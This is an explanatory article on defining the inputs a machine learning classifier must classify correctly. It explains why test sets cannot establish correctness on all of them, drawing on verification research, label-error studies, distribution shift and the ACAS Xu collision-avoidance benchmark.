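# Defining the inputs a machine learning classifier must get right, and why a test set is not enough

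## Legal inputs, testing and verification

The legal inputs of a machine learning classifier are the inputs that it must classify correctly. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. It might sort photographs by the kind of road sign they show, or program files into harmless and malicious ones. A training procedure fits the sorting rule to labelled examples, and the developers then measure how often the rule gives the right class on a test set, a finite list of labelled examples that they kept out of training. The term "legal inputs" comes from *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, a June 2017 blog post by Ian Goodfellow and Nicolas Papernot, two researchers in machine learning security. They observed that the legal inputs often far outnumber the examples in a benchmark's test set, and that anyone who wants to verify a model must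 first define its legal inputs.

### Classifiers as functions

A computer represents an input as a list of numbers. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each a number from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The input space is the set of all such lists. A classifier is a function f that assigns a class to every point in the input space, including meaningless noise. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) notes that most combinations of pixels are such noise, and that nobody cares about their class.

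The classifiers in this literature are mostly neural networks, which chain together many simple operations. A typical unit multiplies its inputs by constants, adds the results and passes the sum through an activation function. A very common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. One of Albarghouthi's first examples is a network with a single input x that computes max(0, 2x + 1). A network for ten classes outputs ten scores, and its answer is the class with the highest score. With two classes, a single score and a threshold are enough.

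### The requirement as a formula

Let L be the legal input set. Let h be the label rule, meaning whatever fixes the correct class of each legal input, such as a formula, a reference program or a panel of people. The requirement on the classifier is then:

for every x in L, f(x) = h(x).

A test set checks this equation at a finite number of points, but the requirement covers all of L, and a single exception makes it false.

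Verification researchers use a slightly more general form. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write the problem as "for every x, P(x) implies Q(f(x))", where the precondition P is a true-or-false condition on the input and the postcondition Q is one on the output. A counterexample is an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q. A verifier is a program that tries to determine whether the implication holds. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines it as returning either "true", or "false" with a counterexample. Because Q depends only on the output, expressing the requirement f(x) = h(x) takes a separate P and Q for each class, so a digit classifier needs ten pairs. For the class "7", P is true for the legal inputs whose correct class is 7, and Q is true when the classifier's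 answer is 7.

The formula is short, but filling it in can be very hard. Albarghouthi contrasts image recognition with a factorial program that Alan Turing proved correct in 1949. Turing could compare the program with a mathematical definition of the factorial, but nobody has such a definition for "contains a cat", and people use machine learning for such tasks because they cannot define them. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) write in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* that writing a proper specification on the input space by hand is no easier than programming a solution to the task directly. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), which describes a tool for writing specifications of machine learning models, gives this difficulty as the reason why research has concentrated on local robustness, a narrower property that concerns only small changes to a known input.

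Labelling errors create a separate problem for the label rule. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, argues that correctness means agreement with an absolute standard. Human labellers are often the best available approximation to that standard, but they make mistakes and fall for optical illusions. On this view, test set labels are evidence about h, and sometimes poor evidence. Geng and colleagues show several MNIST test images whose recorded digit looks wrong to a human reader.

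### Legal inputs as a precondition

Software engineers have long worked with programs that are required to give a correct result only on some inputs. Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, explains the idea with a courier in Paris. The client hands over a package of at most 5 kg, with no side longer than 2 metres, and pays 100 francs; the courier delivers it within four hours. If the package is too heavy, the courier owes the client nothing. The conditions on the package correspond to a routine's precondition, and the delivery corresponds to its postcondition. Under such a contract, a violated precondition is a bug in the calling code, and a violated postcondition is a bug in the routine.

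The same division applies to classifiers. A wrong class for a legal input is a defect in the classifier, while an illegal input that reaches the classifier is a defect in whatever supplied it, perhaps a camera or an upstream filter. Meyer adds that a stronger precondition makes a routine easier to write but harder to call correctly. Similarly, a narrow L makes the requirement easier to meet and to prove, but the rest of the system must keep out more inputs. Anyone judging a claim that a model is correct on all its legal inputs should therefore check how narrow L is before assessing the proof.

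Goodfellow and Papernot drew a comparison with compilers, many of which have undefined behaviour for some inputs. The best-known case is the programming language C. Svoboda's *Undefined Behavior in the C Programming Language* explains that the C standard sets no requirements for some situations. If a program writes to position x of a five-element array, for example, the standard defines the outcome only when x is from 0 to 4. Anything may happen when x = 42, because requiring a check on every access would slow programs down and add complexity. The programmer implicitly guarantees that x will stay in range. Svoboda notes that this guarantee can depend on conditions outside the program, which may create safety and security problems.

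The precondition of a classifier is harder to rely on than that of a C function, partly because it is harder to check. A C programmer can add one line that tests whether x lies between 0 and 4, but a program that tested whether an input is "a photograph of a road sign as a car might meet it" would itself be a classifier that makes errors.

The other difference is that an attacker has no reason to respect the contract. Cordeiro and colleagues hold that a specification should cover only the data manifold, the small part of the input space that contains the inputs met in real use. They reason that the network should never receive anything else in normal operation, so there is no reason to require any particular behaviour elsewhere. This is persuasive for normal operation, but Goodfellow points out that in most settings nothing confines an attacker to naturally occurring inputs. A stop sign that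 someone has defaced to fool a car may resemble nothing in the developers' data, but it is still a stop sign, so a specification written for security has to count it as legal.

### Testing and verification

Goodfellow and Papernot kept apart two choices that are easy to run together. One is the method. Testing means running the system under several conditions and watching for defects; verification means producing a compelling argument that it will not misbehave under a very broad range of circumstances. The other choice is which inputs to cover. Either method can go with either kind of input, and all four combinations exist:

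| | Naturally occurring inputs | Inputs that an attacker may craft |
|---|---|---|
| **Testing** | Accuracy on a test set | Accuracy on a test set after an attack has altered it |
| **Verification** | Bounds on the error rate from statistical learning theory | Proof that a model gives one class throughout a region |

Statistical learning theory, a branch of mathematics, bounds how far the error on new examples is likely to exceed a given level. Goodfellow and Papernot noted that its guarantees are often too conservative for engineers to use and typically hold only for inputs from the same distribution as the training data.

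Adversarial examples are inputs that someone deliberately constructs to make a model err. A common-sense test is to run an attack on every item in the test set and measure the model's accuracy on the results. High accuracy shows only that the model resists that attack. A model that withstands the fast gradient sign method, which uses little computation to find harmful changes to an input, may still fail against attacks that use more.

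Goodfellow and Papernot's central argument is that more testing can raise the lower bound on the number of inputs on which a system fails, but can never supply an upper bound. A tester who finds n such inputs knows that at least n exist, while security requires some reason to believe that at most n exist. They quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra to the same effect: "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." An ordinary verifier handles the case n = 0, since it stops at the first counterexample. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) addresses the general case, which is to count the inputs that violate a property.

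A random test set gives an upper bound of a kind. If a thousand randomly drawn inputs all pass, a high failure rate on further inputs from the same source is very unlikely. For a model that nobody attacks, that may be all the user needs, and Goodfellow and Papernot called testing on natural inputs sufficient for traditional applications. But the failure rate can change when the inputs come from a different source, such as an attacker. In his 2018 lecture, Goodfellow described an attacker who searches for one input that causes a mistake and then sends it every time. Once the attacker finds such an input, the model fails every time, even if its failure rate on random inputs is one in a million.

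In 2017, testing was still useful even for security, because models broke so easily that tests on unusual inputs were enough to expose their flaws. Goodfellow and Papernot expected verification to become necessary once defences improved and tests stopped finding flaws.

### An example with two numbers

A very small classifier shows all of these pieces at once. Its legal set comes from the appendix of Geng and colleagues. An input is a pair of numbers (x0, x1), and it is legal when each number lies in [0, 0.3] or in [0.7, 1]. Call a number in the lower range "low" and one in the upper range "high". The label rule gives class 1 when exactly one of the numbers is high, and class 0 otherwise. Geng and colleagues trained a network for this task on 1,000 random inputs, and used another 1,000 to check it, until its score was perfect. The network here is a different and simpler one, with weights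 set by hand. It has two ReLU units and computes

s = ReLU(x0 − x1) + ReLU(x1 − x0) − 0.5.

The network outputs 1 when s is positive and 0 otherwise. At most one of the two units is above zero at a time, so their sum is the distance between x0 and x1. The network therefore outputs 1 when x0 and x1 are more than 0.5 apart, which seems a sensible way to tell "one high, one low" from "both alike".

| Input | Legal? | Correct class | s | Answer |
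|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | yes | 1 | 0.3 | 1, right |
| (0.2, 0.1) | yes | 0 | −0.4 | 0, right |
| (0.7, 0.3) | yes | 1 | −0.1 | 0, wrong |
| (0.5, 0.5) | no | none | −0.5 | 0, neither right nor wrong |

The pair (0.7, 0.3) is a counterexample, so the requirement is false. To estimate how likely a test is to reveal this, we can compare the area of the failing inputs with the area of the legal set. The legal set consists of four squares with sides of 0.3, so its area is 4 × 0.09 = 0.36. When both numbers are low or both are high, they differ by at most 0.3 and the network is right. When one is high and the other low, they differ by at least 0.4, and the network is wrong if the difference is 0.5 or less. In each of those two squares, the failing inputs form a right triangle in one corner, with two sides of 0.1 and an area of 0.005. Together the triangles cover 0.01, or 2.8% of the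 legal area.

A test point drawn uniformly from the legal set therefore passes with probability 0.972, so a developer who tests this network on 20 independent points has about a 57% chance (0.972^20) of seeing a perfect score. With 100 points, that chance drops to about 6%, but even a larger test can miss smaller error regions. If the constant is 0.41 instead of 0.5, the triangles shrink to 0.03% of the legal area, and the network gets a perfect score on 1,000 points about three times out of four. It still misclassifies (0.7, 0.3), and an attacker who knows that pair can submit it as often as they like.

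No particular output is required for (0.5, 0.5) or any other pair outside the four squares. These illegal pairs make up 64% of the square in which both numbers run from 0 to 1. A verifier that used the whole square as its precondition would need a correct class for each illegal pair, but the label rule doesn't define one.

### Two limits of verifying around known examples

In the two-number example, L has an exact definition, so a verifier can use all of L as the precondition. L has no exact definition for images and most other natural data, so verification has had to start from individual points. The user picks a reference input with a known label and defines a neighbourhood around it in which the correct class should stay the same. The neighbourhood is usually a norm ball, the set of all inputs within a distance ε of the reference input. In the L∞ norm, the distance between two images is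 the largest change in any single pixel, so the ball contains every image in which no pixel differs from the reference by more than ε.

The verifier then tries to show that f assigns the same class to every input in the ball. The model could still be consistently wrong, so correctness also requires that this class match the reference input's label and that the label rule give the same class throughout the ball. The last condition is an assumption about the world, and analyzing the network cannot confirm it.

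Goodfellow and Papernot saw two limits to this approach, one of which is that the neighbourhoods in use are "somewhat arbitrary and conservative". People choose small norm balls because human observers agree that everything in a small enough ball belongs to one class. The true region of constant class is presumably larger and less regular, which makes it harder to write down. The two-number example shows both faults. A ball with ε = 0.05 around (0.9, 0.1) covers one ninth of the square in which the correct class is 1. The network is right everywhere in that ball, but the proof does not cover the failure at (0.7, 0.3). Three quarters of a ball of the same size around (0.7, 0.3) falls outside the legal set, where inputs have no correct class.

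In his lecture, Goodfellow explained that researchers still use norm balls because they can carry a label over from a labeled example to nearby unlabeled points. Paying people to label every altered image would be slow and expensive. Ideally, he said, researchers would evaluate a classifier on the entire input space rather than only on small changes, but they have no way to label the whole space. He called the norm-ball setting a "toy game" for basic research and warned that a certificate for one ball holds only for that ball.

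Other kinds of data need other neighbourhoods. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018) pointed out in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* that, for a malware detector, the changes that matter are those after which the file still runs and does its damage. Such edits need not be small in any norm. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) also finds that norm balls cannot describe many real problems, including those in which the data change between training and use.

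The other limit concerns the reference inputs. Nobody can list all the points near which the classifier ought to be constant, because nobody can imagine every natural input that the future will bring. Better algorithms do not remove this obstacle. They have made verifiers much faster since 2017, although *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) reports that hard cases often remain out of reach within a reasonable computing budget. A faster verifier gets through more balls, but someone still has to say which ones. (Goodfellow and Papernot also raised the possibility that no model will ever be fully accurate and robust, in which case there would be nothing to verify.)

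Without a formal definition of the legal inputs, current practice relies on the available data. Cordeiro and colleagues say the most common approach is to use a union of small regions around the training examples in place of the data manifold, which usually has no precise definition. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that designers want to know about all the "relevant" balls, that this set has no formal definition, and that researchers often estimate it by drawing a ball around each input in a test set. Verification may then give an absolute guarantee for each ball, but the choice of balls still depends on the same finite sample that verification was supposed to improve on.

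## Why a test set covers so little of the legal set

A test set can put an upper bound on a classifier's error rate on the source of the test inputs, which is a narrower conclusion than people often draw. Suppose the classifier has an unknown error rate p on that source, and a tester draws n inputs from it independently. The chance that the classifier gets all n right is (1 − p)^n. If p were large, a perfect score would be unlikely, so the tester can rule out every p for which that chance is below 5%. The largest remaining p solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, and for large n it is close to 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is about 3. With 10,000 test images and no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is therefore about 0.03%.

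The same formula gives the number of tests a target requires. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, applied it to software that estimates the age of shop customers. To show with 95% confidence that the software misses fewer than 5% of under-age customers, a regulator must test it on about 60 of them and find no misses. A limit of 0.5% requires about 600, and 0.2% requires about 1,500. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives 2,995 for a limit of 0.1%. The number of tests is inversely proportional to the limit, so a limit of one in a billion would require three billion test cases with no errors.

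All of these numbers assume that test inputs are drawn independently, and in many test sets they are not. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, studied networks that detect cars in laser scans. Because successive scans from one drive resemble each other, Patel and Jung argue for counting whole recordings instead of scans. By that count, neither KITTI nor nuScenes, two widely used driving datasets, had enough independent recordings to show that the detector met any of the limits they had set. If 10,000 scans come from only 50 drives, a perfect score shows that errors occur in at most about 6% of drives, whereas 10,000 independent scans would show that errors occur in at most about 0.03% of scans. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an audit of a popular archive of time-series data, lists a dataset in which the same five people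 appear in both the training set and the test set, so a good score on it is weak evidence that a classifier will work for anyone else.

The bound also assumes that nobody used the test set to choose the model. If 30 candidate models each have a true error rate of 0.03% and make their mistakes independently, any one of them has only a 5% chance of a perfect score on 10,000 images, but the chance that at least one of them gets a perfect score is about 78%. It is less clear how much this matters in practice. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks and compared choosing the training settings by the score on separate validation data with choosing them by the test score. Choosing on the test set inflated the scores on every benchmark, but usually by less than the scores varied for other reasons, and the ranking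 of the models barely changed. Reusing the test set may therefore do little harm when the goal is to find the better model, but an upper bound on the error rate still requires test data that played no part in the choice.

### An average over one distribution

The quantity that the 3/n rule bounds is a probability:

error rate = P(f(x) ≠ y), with (x, y) drawn from D,

where D is the distribution that the test examples came from and y is the recorded label. It is an average over D, and an average can hide a total failure on a rare kind of input. Suppose that one road-sign photograph in 10,000 shows a sign half covered in snow, and that the classifier gets every one of those wrong. Its error rate may then be as low as 0.01%, well within the bound. A test set of 10,000 photographs has a 37% chance of containing no snowy sign at all. For a car that is facing such a sign, the failure rate is 100%.

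Statisticians have studied whether a cleverer method could give a guarantee for each input. Conformal prediction outputs a set of candidate answers rather than one, and the set contains the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 95%, whatever D may be. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, point out that this guarantee holds on average over all test points, while many users want it to hold for a given individual. No method can give an exact guarantee of that kind without assumptions about D. When the inputs vary continuously, any method that tried would have to output trivial sets, as *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) recounts. Exactly the same input almost never appears twice, so there are no past results for it, and we have to assume that it behaves like nearby inputs. Norm balls rely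 on this kind of assumption about the correct label.

Statistical learning theory does not escape the average either. One of its simplest results covers a finite family of H possible models. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training examples, every model in the family satisfies

error rate on D ≤ error rate on the n examples + √((ln H + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

The left-hand side is the same average over D as before. The result also shows why engineers find such guarantees too conservative. A network with a million 32-bit parameters belongs to a family of 2^32,000,000 models. With the 60,000 training images of MNIST, the square root comes to about 13.6, so the theorem guarantees only that the error rate is below 1,360%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%. Researchers have much sharper bounds, but those also limit only the average error over D.

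### Counting the inputs

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks, with 10,000 images in its test set. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it consists of 3,072 whole numbers from 0 to 255. A common choice of neighbourhood is the L∞ ball with ε = 8/255, in which each number can change by up to 8 in either direction. Each number then has up to 17 possible values, so the ball holds up to 17^3072 images, or about 10^3780. Numbers near 0 or 255 have fewer possible values, but even the ball around a black image holds 9^3072 images, or about 10^2931.

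A larger test set makes no visible difference to such a count. A computer that had tried a billion billion images every second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than 10^36. Random sampling from the ball does give a 3/n bound on the share of its images that the classifier gets wrong. If a tester draws a million images from the ball and the classifier gets them all right, the failing share is probably below three in a million, but that could still mean 10^3774 failing images.

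Testing attacked copies is more efficient than sampling at random, because an attack typically follows the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the pixels raise the score of a wrong class fastest. An attack that takes 100 steps from each of 10 starting points runs the network on 1,000 images per ball, or ten million for the whole CIFAR-10 test set. One mistake is enough to show that the classifier fails on that ball, but a failed search doesn't prove that it gets the whole ball right. The attacked copies also stay inside the balls around the original test images. Two photographs of different cats usually differ by far more than the allowed 8/255 in some pixel, so an attack on one usually can't reach the other.

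Nearly all of those 10^3780 images look the same to a person. They are one photograph with different faint noise, and nobody would want to test them all. Testing every image in the ball one by one is impossible, but a proof that covers them all may still be possible. For a classifier that only adds up weighted pixel values, anyone can calculate the worst image in the ball directly, and checking that image covers the whole ball. Neural networks are harder, but their verifiers also work by reasoning about many inputs at once.

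### A fresh sample from a similar source

So far D has stayed fixed. In practice a model receives inputs from elsewhere, and the mildest such change is a new sample collected in the same way as the old one. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected such samples for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a much larger benchmark with 1,000 classes and 50,000 validation images that most researchers use as a test set. They returned to the original image sources, copied the labelling instructions and built new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model scored 82.9% on the old images, with a 95% confidence interval from 82.5% to 83.2%, and 72.2% on the new ones.

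Recht and colleagues split the gap into three parts: random variation in the new sample, overfitting to the old test set through years of reuse, and a difference between the two distributions. Random variation could account for about one percentage point. Overfitting should have hurt the newest models most, since their designers had the longest time to tune to the old images, but those models lost the least accuracy. The remaining explanation was a difference between the distributions. When the researchers kept only the easiest of their candidate images, they recovered the original accuracies almost exactly. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder, even though they had tried hard to match the old ones.

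Later work has made the drop look smaller. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) tested 315 models in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*. They noticed that many ImageNet photographs show several objects, while the benchmark accepts only one answer. By their count, 48% of the new images had more than one valid label, against 16% of the old ones. Under the usual scoring, the models lost 6 to 14 points on the new set. When any valid label counted as correct, they lost 0 to 11 points, and 78 models lost less than one point.

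This probably explains part of the drop, but how much is uncertain, because the labels for the old and new images came from two separate relabelling projects with different methods. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, annotated the old images again from scratch and found several valid labels on 33.3% of them, about twice the share that Anzaku and colleagues worked with. If the earlier relabelling missed valid answers on the old images, it also understated the models' accuracy on them, and therefore the gap. Anzaku and colleagues report that some difference remains after they account for the number of labels. Whether the models or the scoring caused the drop, it is a problem for someone writing a specification. A careful attempt to sample the same source changed the score by several times the statistical margin of error, and years later researchers still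 disagree about the cause.

### Changed conditions

Most deployed systems face larger changes than that. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026) contrasts the rebuilt ImageNet, where the ranking of models held up, with an experiment in which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich corrupted the test images and accuracy fell sharply. It suggests that the models had fitted a narrow kind of image more than a particular list of images. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) also reports consistently lower scores on shifted data, in this case for large pretrained models that work on spreadsheet-like data, though the loss varied a good deal between datasets. It was largest for data on lead exposure in children, where the shift was socioeconomic, and smallest for voting data from different regions.

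A test set can also share a quirk with the training data that the outside world lacks. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) examines one example, a widely used corpus of real and fake news articles. A standard classifier got 99.12% of 7,766 test articles right, and repeated splits of the data gave almost the same result. But the agency name "(Reuters)" appears in 99.21% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones, so a rule that checked only for that word would be right on about 99.6% of the corpus. The confidence interval for the classifier's accuracy is narrow and correct for this corpus, but it does not measure how well the classifier would do on true stories from other agencies.

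Safeguards around a model can fail in the same way. In the car-detection study, Patel and Jung had the detector discard its most uncertain detections, and chose the cut-off to keep the share of wrong detections among the rest under a limit. That share exceeded some of the limits when cut-offs chosen in clear weather were applied in rain, and when cut-offs chosen for near cars were applied to distant ones. A standard measure of how well the uncertainty scores separate right from wrong detections did not fall in rain, so it did not reveal the problem. These results assume that single scans are independent. With whole recordings as the unit, the data are too few to show whether the cut-offs fail or hold.

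### An adversary who chooses the input

An attacker chooses inputs instead of drawing them from D, and succeeds by finding any legal input that the classifier gets wrong. In the news corpus, an obvious attack is to paste "(Reuters)" into a fake article. Hardly any fake articles in the test set contain the name, so the test score would be almost the same whether or not the attack works.

Rare failures can also be easy to find. An attacker can follow a gradient towards them, and one who can query the model may try thousands of variants with little effort. A 3/n bound limits only how often failures turn up by chance.

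### Wrong labels in the test set

Everything above assumed that the recorded label y is the correct class h(x). Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked this for ten popular test sets. An algorithm used a model's predictions to flag doubtful labels, and five paid workers then reviewed each flagged example, or a sample of them in the largest datasets. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The rate was 0.15% for MNIST (15 images), 0.54% for CIFAR-10, 5.83% for ImageNet and about 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of sketches.

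Even MNIST's 15 images matter for a strict requirement. A classifier that followed the true label rule perfectly would score at most 99.85% on MNIST, while one with a perfect score would be wrong about some digits. The 0.15% is also five times the 0.03% bound that a perfect score on 10,000 images seems to offer. (For 5 of the 15, the workers did not settle on any replacement digit, so a few of these images may have no correct class and arguably do not belong in the legal set.)

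Northcutt and colleagues could only give lower bounds on the number of label errors, since nobody rechecked the examples that the algorithm had passed. For ImageNet, the true figure was about twice as high. Volkov and colleagues' annotators checked all 50,000 validation images and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that 3.8% of the images showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. Some corrections needed evidence from outside the image. One photograph was labeled "Saharan horned viper", a snake that non-experts can barely tell from the American sidewinder. The annotators identified the snake by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Here the label rule depends on where someone took the photograph, which is not part of the classifier's input.

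Wrong labels affect some models' scores more than others. When Volkov and colleagues rescored ten models with the new labels, the general-purpose model GPT-5.4 gained 5.1 points, while EVA-02, which had the highest score on the old labels, gained 0.05. This is probably because models trained on ImageNet's own labels have learned some of the patterns in them, including the mistaken ones. Document classification is a starker example. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports that about 10.5% of that benchmark's scanned documents have the wrong label, yet the best models score up to 98.8%. A model with that score disagrees with only 1.2% of the labels. If the test set has the same share of wrong labels as the rest of the benchmark, the model must reproduce nearly nine in ten of them, and its real error rate is at least 9%.

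Label errors are also concentrated among the images a tester is most likely to examine. A developer looking for legal inputs on which models fail might well start with the images that every model gets wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) examined the 1,892 ImageNet images that all 66 of a set of classifiers got wrong. Of those with a settled annotation, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, the kind of failure the developer would hope to find. On the rebuilt ImageNet test set, 67% of the images that every model got wrong had a wrong label.

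Verification also depends on correct labels. If a reference input has the wrong label, proving that the classifier gives that label throughout the surrounding ball only shows that the classifier is wrong everywhere in the ball.

### Equal accuracy, unequal robustness

A test score doesn't measure how a model behaves between the test points, so two models with the same score may behave very differently there. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) measured how much such models differ. They trained ten networks on MNIST that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the initial weights and other random parts of training. They stopped training each network once it reached 99.4% test accuracy, so the ten scores were nearly identical, with a mean of 99.47% and a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points.

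Le and Cao then ran a leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, on the L∞ ball around each of the first 100 test images, with a limit of five minutes per ball. A network's certified robustness is the share of balls for which the verifier finds a proof. At ε = 0.007, the ten networks' certified robustness averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points, about 500 times the standard deviation of their accuracy. The best and worst networks differed by as much as 83 points.

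Le and Cao repeated the experiment on images of the surface of Mars, which the networks sort by whether they show frost. The ten networks for this task reached about 84% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.198 points. For both tasks, they also split the 100 inputs into two halves and calculated the correlation between the networks' results on the two halves. A high correlation means that a seed that does well on some inputs also does well on others.

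| Dataset | ε | Mean certified robustness | Standard deviation (points) | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 | 0.989 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 | 0.986 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 | 0.966 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 | 0.834 |
| Mars frost | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 | 0.416 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 | 0.311 |
| Mars frost | 0.0007 | 55.8% | 6.3 | 0.455 |
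| Mars frost | 0.0008 | 48.4% | 6.0 | 0.576 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 | 0.733 |

Some of these MNIST networks are much easier to certify than others, and their test accuracy does not show which. Even with only ten seeds, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If the seeds differed only by chance on each image, the standard deviation over 100 images would be about 5 points, and the two halves would not agree so closely.

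The Mars results are weaker evidence. At most values of ε the standard deviation is close to those 5 points, so the seeds may hardly differ in robustness, in which case we would expect a low correlation between the halves. Ten networks are also too few to estimate a correlation precisely. The lowest correlation, 0.311, has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.4 to 0.8. Le and Cao interpret the low correlations as a sign that a "lucky" seed may not keep its advantage on new data, which may well be true but can't be established from these results.

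The results on both datasets have other limits. Le and Cao used a single small architecture, a four-layer residual network, and call the work preliminary. They chose values of ε across the range where certified robustness falls from high to low, where differences between networks are easiest to see. A ball not proved safe within five minutes may still be safe, so some of the spread between networks may come from how hard each one is to analyze. Their definition also counts a ball as certified when the network gives the same wrong answer throughout it, which may matter on the Mars images, where about one answer in six is wrong.

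Le and Cao collected 11 papers that report gains in certified robustness of 2.0 to 9.85 points without confidence intervals, and argue that differences of that size could come from the random seed. For MNIST, the standard deviation was significantly larger than the biggest of those gains. For Mars frost, it was significantly larger than the second biggest, 8.5 points (p = 0.046), but not the biggest (p = 0.17). The comparison is a little unfair because Le and Cao used ordinary training, while papers in this field often use methods designed to make proofs easier. Networks trained with those methods might vary less, but the 11 papers don't give readers a way to check.

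The spread between seeds matters less to someone approving one particular network than to a researcher comparing methods, because the verifier's proofs concern that network's actual weights and hold regardless of the seed. But the percentage comes from only 100 inputs, so it has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, and it is probably also too high if the developer picked the seed for its high percentage. Le and Cao recommend measuring certified robustness on large and varied sets of inputs that nobody used in training. A buyer could also ask the developer to choose the network before anyone draws those inputs.

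## Deciding which inputs are legal

The two-number classifier needed one line to define its legal set. For a classifier in real use, someone has to draw the boundary, usually in one of four ways: by giving ranges for measured quantities, by documenting operating conditions, by asking human judges, or by working out what an attacker can submit. (Norm balls around known examples are only a substitute for such a boundary.)

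### Ranges of measured quantities

When the inputs are a few physical measurements, engineers can define the legal inputs by setting a range for each measurement. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, which issues turn advisories to unmanned aircraft to prevent collisions. Its original design looks up each advisory in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too large for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained neural networks that replace the table and take up less than 3 megabytes. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested an early verifier on these networks, which are still a standard benchmark.

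The networks sort encounters between the system's own aircraft, called the ownship, and another aircraft, the intruder. There are five classes: "clear of conflict", which calls for no turn, and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system also takes account of the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, which the developers reduced to nine values. They trained one network for each of the 45 combinations, and each network has five inputs:

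| Input | Full range | Range in property 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder (feet) | 0 to 60,760 | 1,500 to 1,800 |
| Direction of the intruder, seen from the ownship (radians) | −π to π | −0.06 to 0.06 |
| Intruder's heading relative to the ownship's (radians) | −π to π | 3.10 to π |
| Ownship's speed (feet per second) | 100 to 1,200 | 980 to 1,200 |
| Intruder's speed (feet per second) | 0 to 1,200 | 960 to 1,200 |

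Property 3 is one of ten that Katz and colleagues checked. It covers nearly head-on encounters, in which the intruder is straight ahead and flying in almost the opposite direction. The precondition P is true when all five inputs lie in the ranges in the last column, and the postcondition Q is true when the network gives any answer other than "clear of conflict". For 42 of the 45 networks, Katz and colleagues proved that Q is true whenever P is. They left out the other three, which handle encounters where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will keep their vertical separation for at least another minute.

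The proof establishes less than the description of the property suggests. By volume, the region is about one forty-millionth of the full domain, though its share of real encounters may be larger. Inside the region, the property rules out only one of the five possible answers, so a network that always answered "weak left" would pass. The two aircraft are also approaching each other at 1,940 feet per second or more and will meet in less than a second, so no turn could keep them apart if they are at the same altitude. Finally, the property leaves out an intruder with a relative heading of −3.12, which is also coming almost straight at the ownship. Angles jump from π to −π at the head-on direction, and the region covers only one side of the jump.

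The other properties also restrict the answer, but for most encounters no property gives a correct class. Property 5 names the right answer, "strong right", but only for one network and only for a slow intruder that is close and approaching from the left. Property 7 covers the entire domain of one network, but it only rules out strong turns. The lookup table could label every encounter, but Katz and colleagues report that the networks can sometimes do better than the table, so agreeing with it is not quite the same as being correct.

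According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the properties came from the engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software. Not all of them turned out to be real requirements. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower than the ownship. The verifier found violations in 35 networks, but Katz and colleagues explain that these were acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. The violation of property 8 was a real fault. The network contradicted the lookup table, and the developers planned to retrain it. A counterexample can therefore reveal a mistake in either the specification or the network, and someone who knows the application has to decide which.

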